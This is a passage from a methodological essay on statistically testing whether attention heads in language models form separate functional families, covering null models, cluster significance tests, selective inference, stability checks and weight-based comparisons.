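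The researcher also has to decide how much weight each function gets. Averaging the tasks for each function before clustering prevents the function with the most tasks from dominating, but equal weights are also a choice, since no one knows how many functions a model has or which should count as separate roles. The safest approach is to repeat the clustering with different weights, for example by doubling each function's weight in turn and then leaving each function out in turn. In the four-head example, the best grouping switches from AB/CD to AC/BD as soon as the second operation gets more weight than the first. In the six-head model B, doubling the weight of either role leaves the two tight trios intact.

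## Testing whether there are separate groups at all

Clustering algorithms divide heads even when there are no gaps between them, and the usual scores can make the division look good. Suppose a very large number of heads have scores on one role spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the analyst cuts them in half at 0.5. For a head with score $x$ in the lower half, the mean distances to its own half and to the other half are

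$$a(x) = x^2 + \left(\tfrac12 - x\right)^2, \qquad b(x) = \tfrac34 - x.$$

Since $a$ never exceeds $b$, the head's silhouette is $1-a/b$. The average over the lower half, which by symmetry is also the average over the upper half, is

$$2\int_0^{1/2}\left(1-\frac{x^2+(\frac12-x)^2}{\frac34-x}\right)dx \;=\; 2-\tfrac54\ln 3 \;\approx\; 0.63.$$

The six evenly spaced heads of model A scored 0.51, and the score rises towards 0.63 as more heads fill the same line. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2020) describes a convention that treats a mean silhouette above 0.5 as evidence of clusters and one above 0.7 as strong evidence. The evenly spaced heads pass the lower threshold, and so does a single bell curve cut at its mean, which scores about 0.55.

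The convention works better for round clouds. When Dalmaijer and colleagues drew 120 points from a single round cloud in two dimensions, the k-means score never reached 0.5 in 100 attempts. But role profiles often form a stretched cloud, which behaves more like the line, because a head's general importance raises or lowers all its scores together.

Modularity Q has the same weakness. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, linked points at random and then looked for the division with the highest Q. With 200 points and a 2 per cent chance of a link between any two, a random group of about 29 points contains around 8 links. There are so many ways to divide the network, however, that one can typically find seven groups with about 36 links inside each, which gives a Q of about 0.49. For $S$ points and a link probability of $p$,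 they give the approximation

$$Q \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt S}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Wang's network of GPT-2 small has 133 heads and 717 links, so $pS$ is about 10.8 and the formula gives a Q of 0.27, compared with 0.283 for Wang's partition. The comparison is rough because the formula doesn't account for link weights or for some heads having many more links than others. Still, a Q of this size is weak evidence of communities. The evidence from ablating the copying community does not depend on Q.

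A continuum can have an even higher Q. If 100 heads form a ring and each links only to its two nearest neighbours, the best division has a Q of $1-2/\sqrt{100}=0.8$, although the ring has no natural place to cut. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare Q with its value in random networks.

### Null models

The general remedy is a null model, which generates artificial data that keep some features of the real data but contain no families. The researcher makes hundreds of these data sets, clusters each one the same way as the real data, and counts how many score at least as well as the real heads. The meaning of a low count depends on which features the null model kept.

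| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each role's scores across all heads | Each role's distribution of scores | Every relation between roles | Some roles' scores are related |
| Shuffle each role's scores within layers | The same, plus differences between layers | Relations between roles within a layer | Some roles are related beyond what depth explains |
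| Draw data with one peak and the same covariance | Correlations between roles, including general importance | Gaps and separate peaks | The profiles have a shape that one simple cloud does not explain |
| Score a network with random weights | The architecture, prompts and scoring method | Everything the model learned | Training contributed to the structure |

The first null model is too easy to beat. Suppose heads' scores on eight roles come from a single bell-shaped cloud, and every pair of roles correlates at 0.5 because some heads matter more than others for everything. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give the share of the inertia that the best division of such a cloud into two removes:

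$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the direction in which the profiles vary most, and the sum is the total variance. In this example the ratio is 4.5/8, so two clusters remove 36 per cent of the inertia. Shuffling each role separately leaves a round cloud with a ratio of 1/8, from which two clusters remove only about 8 per cent. With 1,000 heads, two clusters would remove more inertia from the unshuffled data than from any shuffled copy, and a researcher could report highly significant families in a cloud that has none. Profiles from a battery that repeats the same task would also exceed this null model, for the same reason.

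Shuffling within layers removes one source of false families. Pandey used it to test whether the same heads are involved in agreeing with a user's false belief and in judging statements. If both tasks depend mostly on the same layers, their lists of top heads will overlap more than random lists, even when the heads within those layers are unrelated. For example, in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, two random lists of 32 heads share one head on average. If the heads in both lists come evenly from the same four layers, the expected overlap is eight.

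Pandey therefore shuffled the heads' labels only within each layer, 10,000 times for each of eight models. The real overlap was significant in all eight at p < 0.0001, about the lowest value 10,000 shuffles can establish. This is good evidence that the two tasks share heads, but it doesn't show that heads form separate families. Using this null model to test a clustering requires shuffling each role independently, because moving whole profiles between heads would leave the clusters unchanged.

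### Data with a single peak

A stricter null model keeps the correlations and removes only the gaps. SigClust, the best-known test of this kind, defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. It tests whether splitting the real data in two removes more inertia than splitting Gaussian data with the same covariance. But data without separate groups can also be non-Gaussian. Splitting points spread evenly along a line into two halves removes 75 per cent of their inertia, compared with 64 per cent for a bell curve, so with enough heads SigClust would find clusters in evenly spread data.

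Helgeson and Bair's test replaces the Gaussian with a distribution fitted to the data. For attention heads it would work as follows:

1. Scale each role to a variance of 1, divide the heads into two clusters, and record the inertia that remains as a share of the total.
2. Smooth each role's distribution just enough to leave one peak.
3. Draw artificial scores for each role from its smoothed distribution.
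4. Combine the roles so that the artificial scores have the same covariance as the real ones.
5. Cluster the artificial heads and record the same share.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets with a share at least as low as the real one.

This is the most useful of the four null models for testing claims about families, because it preserves general importance and the correlations between similar tasks. Rejecting it does not prove that there are gaps, though. A covariance cannot describe a curved or branching cloud, so the test might also reject this null when the heads form one continuous curve.

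In one dimension, the uniform distribution is the hardest single-peaked distribution to tell apart from two groups. Helgeson and Bair cite a proof that no such worst case exists in several dimensions, so for any null model, some other single-peaked distribution would score higher.

### The gap statistic and the dip test

The gap statistic can return one group, which the elbow rule and the silhouette cannot. As Tibshirani and Walther (2005) explain, inertia tends to fall with every added group, so a fall is not informative by itself. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare it with the fall in reference data. If $I_k$ is the inertia with $k$ groups, the gap is

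$$\text{Gap}(k) = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log I_k^{\text{ref}}\right] - \log I_k ,$$

where the mean is over many reference data sets, usually spread evenly over a box around the real data. The rule picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after an allowance for error in the simulations.

When heads are spread evenly along a line, splitting them into two groups lowers the inertia by 75 per cent in both the real and the reference data, so the gap does not grow and the rule should pick one group. The inertia fell by 77 per cent in model A, as expected for six evenly spaced heads, and by 99.8 per cent in model B.

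With several roles, the shape of the box affects the result, and R Documentation's *clusGap*, the manual page for a widely used version of the method, describes a setting for it. A box aligned with the original roles ignores their correlations, so those correlations alone can make the heads look clustered, as with the shuffled scores. A box aligned with the directions in which the profiles vary most is better. Dalmaijer and colleagues add that the gap statistic was designed for groups that do not overlap, so it may miss overlapping families.

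The dip test looks for a gap directly, one variable at a time. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, define the dip as the distance between the data's cumulative distribution $F$, which gives the fraction of heads at or below each score, and the closest single-peaked distribution $G$:

$$\text{dip}(F) = \min_{G}\ \max_x \left|F(x)-G(x)\right|$$

The dip is 0 for any distribution with one peak and approaches 0.25 for two equal, very tight groups. The p-value is the chance that a sample of the same size from an even spread would have a dip at least as large. The test therefore uses the even line as its case of no groups.

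The dip test can miss real groups. Hivert and colleagues clustered measurements of 333 penguins from three species, and the clusters matched the species closely. They ran the dip test on four body measurements for each pair of clusters, and it found a gap in only 2 of the 12 comparisons, both for flipper length. Small differences in many variables can separate groups even if no single variable has a gap. A dip test on each role separately may therefore find no gap even when the heads' full profiles fall into families.

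One way around this is to place every head on the line between two cluster centres and test whether their positions leave a gap. The centres should come from one half of the prompts and the positions from the other, so that noise does not widen the gap. The test must include all the heads between the two clusters, since dropping the weak or mixed ones can create a gap.

With every null model, the artificial data must go through the same steps as the real data, including any selection of the strongest heads, rescaling of their scores and choice of the best of several values of $k$. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2015) shows how much rescaling can change the clusters. In data on American households, Gelman and Hennig added a constant to savings before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the constant is $1, the gap between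 no savings and $1,000 is as large as the gap between $1,000 and $1 million, and the clustering always separates the households without savings. A much larger constant removes the gap between these households and the rest. Head scores contain many values near zero, so a logarithm could create a "family" of inactive heads in the same way.

### Scores from a network with random weights

None of these methods can show whether a pattern comes from the model or from the prompts and the scoring. A network with random weights can help. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a careful way to build one by replacing each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Another version keeps the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and randomises the rest.

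The study trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It then measured how well automatic descriptions of the features matched the text that activated them. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those of a control designed to score at chance. A researcher who saw only the trained networks' scores might have credited training with a result that random networks also produce.

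For attention heads, the researcher would run the whole battery of tests on the random network and cluster its heads. If long prompts or answer formats produce families there too, those families are not learned functions. This comparison works for attention patterns and probes, but it is too easy to pass with ablation scores, because a random network cannot do the tasks and ablating its heads gives little but noise. Beating this null model does not show that there are gaps between groups of heads, since training can produce a continuum.

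### Testing a difference between clusters

After clustering, researchers often test whether the groups differ on some role and report a tiny p-value. If the test uses the same scores that formed the groups, the result is invalid. Suppose 200 heads have scores drawn from one bell curve, and the analyst splits them at the mean. The halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and a standard t-test gives a t of about 19, where anything above 2 counts as significant. The test is valid only if the groups were chosen before seeing the scores, and a clustering algorithm uses the scores to choose groups that differ.

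Hivert and colleagues demonstrated this with penguins of one species and sex, which should not contain distinct groups. They divided the penguins into three clusters and compared each pair of clusters on four measurements, using a t-test for each. Nine of the 12 tests were significant. In simulations from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the standard test found a difference between clusters with equal true means in 85 to 100 per cent of runs.

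Testing the groups on separate data does not necessarily help. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that false positives stay extremely common even when one data set defines the groups and an independent one tests them, because the analyst still assigns the new items to groups by their scores. With attention heads, the analyst could instead cluster on half of the prompts and test the same heads on the other half. That removes the effect of noise, but if the heads were spread evenly along a line, with no separate groups, those at one end would still differ significantly from those at the other, because their scores really differ.

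Corrected tests calculate how often two clusters would differ this much among only the data sets in which the algorithm would return the same clusters, rather than treating the groups as fixed. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the analyst keeps each cluster's shape and considers moving the two clusters closer together or further apart. If the clusters are two halves of one cloud, they cannot move much closer before the algorithm draws the boundary elsewhere. The observed distance is therefore unremarkable among the positions that preserve the clusters, and the p-value is large. If the clusters are well separated, the algorithm would still return them if they were much closer, so a large distance between them is surprising if their true means are equal.

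This method requires the analyst to know the covariance of the data. Chen and Gao remove that requirement by testing whether all the items in both clusters share one mean. They compare the real data with random rearrangements that have the same overall mean and covariance and still produce the same clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) gives a version for one variable, which would suit comparing two head families on one role.

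Corrected tests have less power. On the full set of penguins, where the species do differ, the t-test found 11 of the 12 differences and the better of Hivert and colleagues' two corrected tests found 7. The simpler of the two also failed in simulations with extra clusters between the pair being tested, however far apart the true groups were, because moving the outer clusters together immediately changed the clustering. Both tests assume Gaussian data, although the one-variable version worked fairly well when that assumption was false. For head families, a significant result from a corrected test is better evidence than one from an ordinary t-test, but it is evidence of a difference in means, not of an empty space between the families.

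### Stable clusters without groups

Researchers often defend a clustering by showing that it recurs. The clustering of the even line recurs perfectly, since the best two centres are always at 0.25 and 0.75. *Clustering without clusters* (von Wegner and Hermann, October 2026) shows that the same thing happens in realistic data.

Von Wegner and Hermann study EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Many EEG researchers use k-means to sort these recordings into a few recurring patterns called microstates. They argue that the patterns are distinct because the cluster centres are reproducible and because a combined rule called the meta-criterion picks a definite number of clusters. Von Wegner and Hermann tested a version of this rule that takes the median of the numbers chosen by seven criteria, including the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index.

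They applied both arguments to four systems of equations whose solutions trace connected paths without separate groups. One models two interacting populations of neurons whose activity goes round a closed loop. In 50 simulations of each system, the meta-criterion gave a clear result of between four and eight clusters. The rule excludes numbers below four, but that does not explain why it selected particular values above the minimum.

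The centres were also reproducible. The researchers measured the distance from each centre to the nearest centre from another simulation. These distances were much smaller than those for points chosen at random from the same paths. The systems spend more time in some regions than in others, so k-means puts its centres in similar places each time.

The researchers then ran HDBSCAN on the four systems and on 125,000 EEG patterns from 50 people. It returned a single cluster in every case, and a second method, which tracks how nearby points join up, also found one connected structure. This confirms what the equations imply for the four systems, but it is less conclusive for the EEG data because HDBSCAN can miss overlapping groups. Even so, the two usual arguments for distinct microstates are weak, because both also succeed where no groups exist.

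Nellen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Adding a term that rewards clustering doubled the agreement between training runs. They expected agreement to peak at the true number of groups, but they found no clear peak between 5 and 60 groups and concluded that the neurons probably form a continuum. The same method reached an ARI of 0.96 between runs in the marmoset retina, where distinct cell types are well established.

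A claim about families therefore requires stable clusters, but stability does not prove that the heads form separate groups. It shows that one division fits the data better than the alternatives, and the best division of a continuum can be just as reproducible as a division at a real gap. Finding similar clusters in several language models is not proof either, because all of the models may have the same kind of continuum.

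### How much separation and how many heads

Real groups can also go undetected. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated groups with known separations and counted how often the silhouette reached 0.5. They measure separation by $\Delta$, which combines the differences on all the variables:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_r \delta_r^2}$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the difference between two groups' means on role $r$, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The table gives the percentage of 100 simulations in which k-means passed the threshold.

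| True groups | Total items | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 20 | 10 | 55 | 92 | 100 |
| Two equal | 40 | 3 | 38 | 97 | 100 |
| Two equal | 160 | 0 | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% and 90% | 20 | 6 | 26 | 64 | 92 |
| 10% and 90% | 40 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 98 |
| 10% and 90% | 160 | 0 | 3 | 59 | 100 |

Separation affects detection far more than sample size does. At a separation of 3, adding items makes detection less likely, because the silhouette converges to its true value, which is below 0.5. The 0.5 threshold therefore usually rejects two real groups at this separation but accepts the even line. A comparison with a suitable null model should instead gain power as the number of heads grows.

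Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 items in each group and a separation of at least 4. Detecting a group that contains only 10 per cent of the items requires a separation of about 5 with k-means and 6 with HDBSCAN. Methods such as c-means, which give each item a degree of membership in every group, detected groups of equal size at a separation of 3 and produced no false positives in the simulations with one round cloud.

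With eight roles, two families have a separation of 4 if they differ by 1.4 standard deviations on every role, or by 4 on a single role. Near-duplicate roles should count as one, because repeating a task inflates $\Delta$. Specialised heads could reach this separation, but their families are often small. The induction groups in the two protein models contained 12 of 102 heads and 7 of 149, well below the recommended size. Judging by their scores, the separation may be large enough to compensate, but an unremarkable silhouette would not have ruled such a family out.

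### Is there a right null model?

Some researchers doubt that any null model can settle whether separate groups exist. A psychiatry team had used brain scans to divide patients with major disorders into subtypes. Winter and Hahn objected that the team should have tested the clusters for statistical significance, and suggested the SigClust procedure. Replying for the team in *Molecular Psychiatry*, Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022) called the search for a null model futile, arguing that "cluster" has no universal definition and that it is far from clear what "no structure" would mean. SigClust avoids this problem only by assuming that each cluster is Gaussian, which nobody had shown for these patients. Zhang and colleagues see clusters as a way to explore data, and think researchers should judge them by their usefulness and by whether they match other kinds of data. The team's subtypes also differed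 in brain anatomy, genetic risk and gene expression.

They are right about the Gaussian assumption, as the even line shows. But their alternative does not establish whether the subtypes are separate. If patients varied continuously along one dimension that affected both brain activity and anatomy, those in the two halves of the range would also differ in anatomy. A division that matches other data reflects something real, but the difference may still be one of degree.

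Gelman and Hennig's position is more workable. They agree that the data cannot determine what counts as a cluster, so the researcher has to choose a definition and state it. For the household data, they describe a null model that reproduced the relations between variables as closely as possible but gave each continuous variable, such as savings, a single peak. They note that rejecting an unrealistic null model would have been easy and uninformative. If the real data are no more clustered than a careful null model would produce, they contain no evidence of clusters in the chosen sense. If they are more clustered, the strength of the conclusion depends on how convincingly the null model captures everything except clustering.

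The definition of "no families" can depend on what is claimed about attention heads. An engineer who groups heads only to decide which ones to compress does not need gaps between the groups, and can judge them by how well the compressed model works. A researcher who claims that heads divide into families with few heads in between needs a null model with no families, meaning a continuous cloud of heads with one peak. The null model also needs the same correlations between roles as the real heads and, since depth alone can separate heads, the same differences between layers.

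## Checking the families with new tasks and with measurements that need no tasks

A clustering can beat a strict null model and still describe only the tasks that produced it. In the example of four heads and two unrelated operations, tasks that test only the first operation give the families AB and CD. No null model built from those scores could reveal that these families are uninformative about the second operation. New tasks would reveal it, and measurements that use no tasks might too.

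### Holding out a kind of task

In a held-out test, the analyst groups heads into families using some tasks and checks whether the families predict the heads' scores on others. The analyst should split the tasks by kind, because a random split puts similar tasks on both sides, and the families then nearly always pass.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how stable a list of heads is in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They listed the 100 heads that attended most to the part of an image that a question was about. Lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so this test alone would have made the list look almost perfectly stable. Replacing comic strips with photographs left a median of 84 heads in common. Changing the question, from what is happening in a numbered panel to a request to find an object,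 left 55. Changing which tokens' attention they measured, for instance from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, left 49.

The full test has five steps:

1. Sort the tasks into kinds before looking at the scores, keeping all versions of a task together.
2. Set one kind aside, and use only the rest to select heads, scale their scores and form families.
3. For each held-out task, calculate how much of the variation between heads the families explain.
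4. Shuffle the family labels among heads in the same layer many times and recalculate. This keeps each family's size and its number of heads per layer.
5. Repeat with each kind of task set aside in turn.

The share explained on task $r$ is

$$\eta_r^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar{x}_{c,r}-\bar{x}_r)^2}{\sum_h (x_{h,r}-\bar{x}_r)^2},$$

where $x_{h,r}$ is head $h$'s score, $\bar{x}_{c,r}$ is the average in family $c$, $n_c$ is the family's size and $\bar{x}_r$ is the average over all heads. In the four-head example, the families AB and CD explain all of the variation on any task for the first operation. On a task for the second, each family has one head that scores 1 and one that scores 0, so both families average 0.5 and explain nothing.

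Random groups would do better than that. On average, $k$ random groups of $N$ heads explain $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variation, which is a third for four heads in two pairs and 0.7 per cent for 1,000 heads in eight families. Shuffling the family labels within each layer gives a higher baseline if depth predicts both the families and the scores. A family that fills whole layers cannot beat this baseline, because the shuffling leaves it unchanged, so the scores cannot be used to separate function from depth.

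One random grouping is not enough for comparison. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of heads to attend to either the right picture or a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the two cases. For random sets matched by layer, this difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so the chosen heads could have looked either excellent or useless if compared with a single random set. Xu found that the spread depends on the model. Ablating different random sets gave results with a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B, while in Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on which heads were in the set. With 20 random groupings, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a thousand or more groupings is better.

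Noise in the scores limits how much the families can explain. If the scores on a held-out task have a reliability of 0.5, even perfect families should explain only about half of the variation. General importance raises the amount explained, since a family of generally important heads will score high on almost any new task. The analyst can correct for this by predicting each held-out score from the head's mean score on the other tasks, then testing how well the families explain the remaining variation.

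Two halves of a continuous range can also pass this test, so passing it does not show that there are gaps between families. A useful second check is to predict the held-out scores from the heads' full profiles, fitting the prediction on half of the heads and testing it on the rest. If the profiles predict the scores much better than the family labels do, differences between heads in the same family also carry over to new tasks, and the labels discard those differences.

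Some published experiments come close to this test. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to favour words already in its prompt. It sorts prompts into families of relations, such as part–whole and taxonomy, each with several subtypes. In three runs, interventions on heads had transfer scores of 0.51 to 0.73 within a subtype, 0.07 to 0.28 between subtypes of one family, and −0.17 to −0.10 between families. The paper centres some transfer scores, so a negative value may mean only below-average transfer. The order of the scores still supports the families. But in two other models, searches on single subtypes rediscovered 79 of the 80 heads that matter across all relations. The relation families therefore seem to share most of their heads and may differ mainly in how the model uses those heads.

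Transfer between tasks does not always match the way researchers group them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* selected the top 3 per cent of task-recognition heads using film reviews, then ablated them on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on another set of film reviews and on two sets of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. It fell less on a third set of such problems. Holding out several kinds of task in turn protects against a misleading result from one badly chosen kind.

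### Dropping and reweighting tasks

Two checks take less work and need no separate test scores. In one, the analyst drops each kind of task in turn, clusters the heads again and records the ARI between the new grouping and the original, using active heads only. Suppose the four-head battery has nine tasks for the first operation and one for the second. Dropping the single task leaves the groups AB and CD unchanged, for an ARI of 1. Dropping the nine tasks gives AC and BD, for an ARI of −0.5. The analyst should report every value, because the average of 0.25 would hide this difference.

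A low ARI is not always a problem. Any clustering should lose its induction family when the induction tasks are removed. A low ARI is more worrying if removing those tasks rearranges families that are supposed to do something else.

The other check gives less weight to tasks that nearly duplicate one another. If $\rho_{rs}$ is the correlation between tasks $r$ and $s$ across heads, a simple choice is

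$$w_r = \frac{1}{\sum_s \rho_{rs}^2}, \qquad d(x,y)^2 = \sum_r w_r (x_r-y_r)^2,$$

where the sum over $s$ includes the task itself. Nine identical tasks each get a weight of 1/9 and together count as one, so both divisions of the four heads return to a silhouette of 0.17. Two tasks that correlate at 0.9 get 0.55 each and count as 1.1 tasks between them. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.6.

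The analyst should remove general importance before calculating these correlations, because otherwise nearly all tasks will look like duplicates. Like averaging, the weights can hide that two different operations use the same heads, so it is safest to check that the same families appear with and without the weights.

### One copying task and 75 circuits

Heads can also seem to specialise in particular inputs because the method for finding them is unstable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common its words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training text, or from a mixture of all four.

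For each condition, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and multi-layer perceptrons that can do the task almost alone. Their algorithm removes connections that hardly affect the output. They ran it on three samples of words for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits. The last column shows how well connections found for only one condition worked on the others. The researchers added these connections to the ones common to all conditions, then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition where the connections were found.

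| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain elsewhere as a share of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for common and rare words share little more than a third of their connections, but two circuits for the same frequency band share hardly more, so the low overlap is little evidence of specialisation. Connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much on the others. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

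Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models relied on different components for each rule. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, while circuits from repeated searches under one rule overlapped by 0.79. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

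The heads with clear roles were stable. In Pythia 410M, seven of the eight induction heads belonged to the core common to every condition, as did all the induction heads in Pythia 1B. The connections that changed between searches disproportionately involved sink heads and heads with diffuse attention. This suggests that recognised copying heads will recur in a clustering, while the weaker heads grouped with them will change with the sample.

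The study compares connections, so its numbers do not apply directly to heads. A head can remain important even when the connections it needs change. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, which is closer to how ablation treats whole heads, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Still, the same check applies to a role-by-head matrix. If two sets of prompts select different heads, the analyst should repeat the selection on new samples of each set, then test whether the heads from one set also work on the other.

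### Comparing heads by their weights

A head's weights do not depend on any choice of prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses them to compare heads. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from 64. The projection kernel measures how far two of these 64-dimensional subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

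$$PK = \lVert U^{\top}U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, taken one pair of directions at a time. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces would score about 64²/768, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The couplings in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* give more influence to directions with large weights, whereas the kernel counts all directions equally.

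Like those couplings, the kernel can show whether a later head can read what an earlier one writes. It can also show whether two heads resemble each other, which is what matters for families, by comparing their query matrices or their output matrices. The paper tests both uses on heads that earlier research had classified, mostly by studying the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary.

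The kernel recovered several known links, including those from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. It also led the researchers to a head with strong links to many others, and they found that this head attends mostly to its own position. But the kernel was weaker at finding links from outputs to values, where two other measures did clearly better, and it missed known links from induction heads to the heads that suppress the repeated name.

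A pair of heads from the same class scored higher for similarity than another pair about 81 per cent of the time. But most of the pairs that the kernel ranks as similar have no known class in common, because so few pairs belong to the same class. Induction heads, for example, account for 15 of 10,296 pairs. When the researchers ranked the pairs by the kernel, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.047, where 1 would mean that all same-class pairs came first. That was far above chance and the best score among the five measures they compared.

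Some of those pairs may be real families that nobody has named. Only 36 of the 144 heads have a class, and those classes come from tasks, so a measure that found a family of heads for punctuation would score lower on this benchmark. We can use the known classes to check that a weight-based measure detects something functional, but not to determine how much it gets wrong. Another difficulty is that in many recent models, groups of heads share one set of key and value weights, so they look identical on those matrices.

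Structure in the weights also need not produce separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even. Each module could recognise its own digit and needed to send only one bit to the other. With a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules,

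$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which cannot exceed 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, three different measures found only weak specialisation. In an earlier version with larger modules, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), two of the three measures began to rise only above 0.49, when the modules had less than 1 per cent of the possible connections between them.

Specialisation was stronger when the two digits were unrelated, and when each module had too few neurons to recognise both. These are tiny networks with modules imposed in advance, so their thresholds do not apply to transformers. But they do show that a network can have a high Q even when its modules have mixed functions.

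### Grouping heads by their course through training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, grouped heads by how they developed. For each head, they kept the rest of the network fixed, sampled many small changes to the head's weights, and measured the average rise in the model's loss, its prediction error. The estimate is

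$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right),$$

where $w^*$ is the head's current weights, $w$ a nearby sample, $\ell$ the loss, $n$ the number of texts and $\beta$ a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work about equally well, so the head takes less information to specify. Repeating the estimate throughout training gives each head a curve.

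The model had two layers of eight heads and no multi-layer perceptrons. k-means on the curves gave the same groups as the heads' observed behaviour, even though the method does not use attention patterns. The groups were previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens. But the multigram class contains all 11 heads that did not fit another class, including two that match brackets, so part of the agreement is with a leftover category.

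The method doesn't require a set of tasks, but its results still depend on the text used. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the model's training data. On computer code, one had a much higher coefficient than the other, and ablating it did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Using different text could therefore split the induction family.

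The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than their size. The method also requires copies of the model saved during training, which many developers do not release. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) continued the work on the same 3-million-parameter model and added three versions trained with different starting weights and data order. Neither study shows whether development during training separates families in a full-sized model.

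### Retrained copies and different models

If a family reflects something that training reliably produces, it should recur when developers train the same model again. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* tests this for individual heads, using up to 50 separately trained copies of each of 26 model designs. Head numbers don't correspond across copies, so the researchers matched each head to the head with the most similar attention in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the similarities of these best matches.

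In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled their neighbours within a single copy more closely, which made good matches easier to find and allowed several heads to share the same match. Training with AdamW, a common method that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that copies can reach similar results while splitting the computation differently among their heads.

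The time at which heads form may recur across models more consistently than their position. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed previous-token attention in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. It emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of them, somewhat earlier in the larger models. The layer where it was strongest varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. Trott therefore distinguishes five ways in which heads can correspond: by function, time of formation, position, relations to other heads, and region of weight space. Researchers who claim that a family is universal should specify which of these they mean.

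Unrelated models are more alike in which parts of a text receive attention than in how that attention is divided among heads. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 models, weighting each head's attention by the size of its output. Largely the same parts of a document received the most attention in each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus of the others. To compare heads, Maiorca and colleagues divided each model into ten bands of depth and measured each band's share of the total weighted attention. These shares correlated at 0.99 between two halves of the documents within a model, but at only 0.37 between models with different architectures. The shares measure how much heads attend and write, not what they do, so models could still contain similar families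 at different depths.

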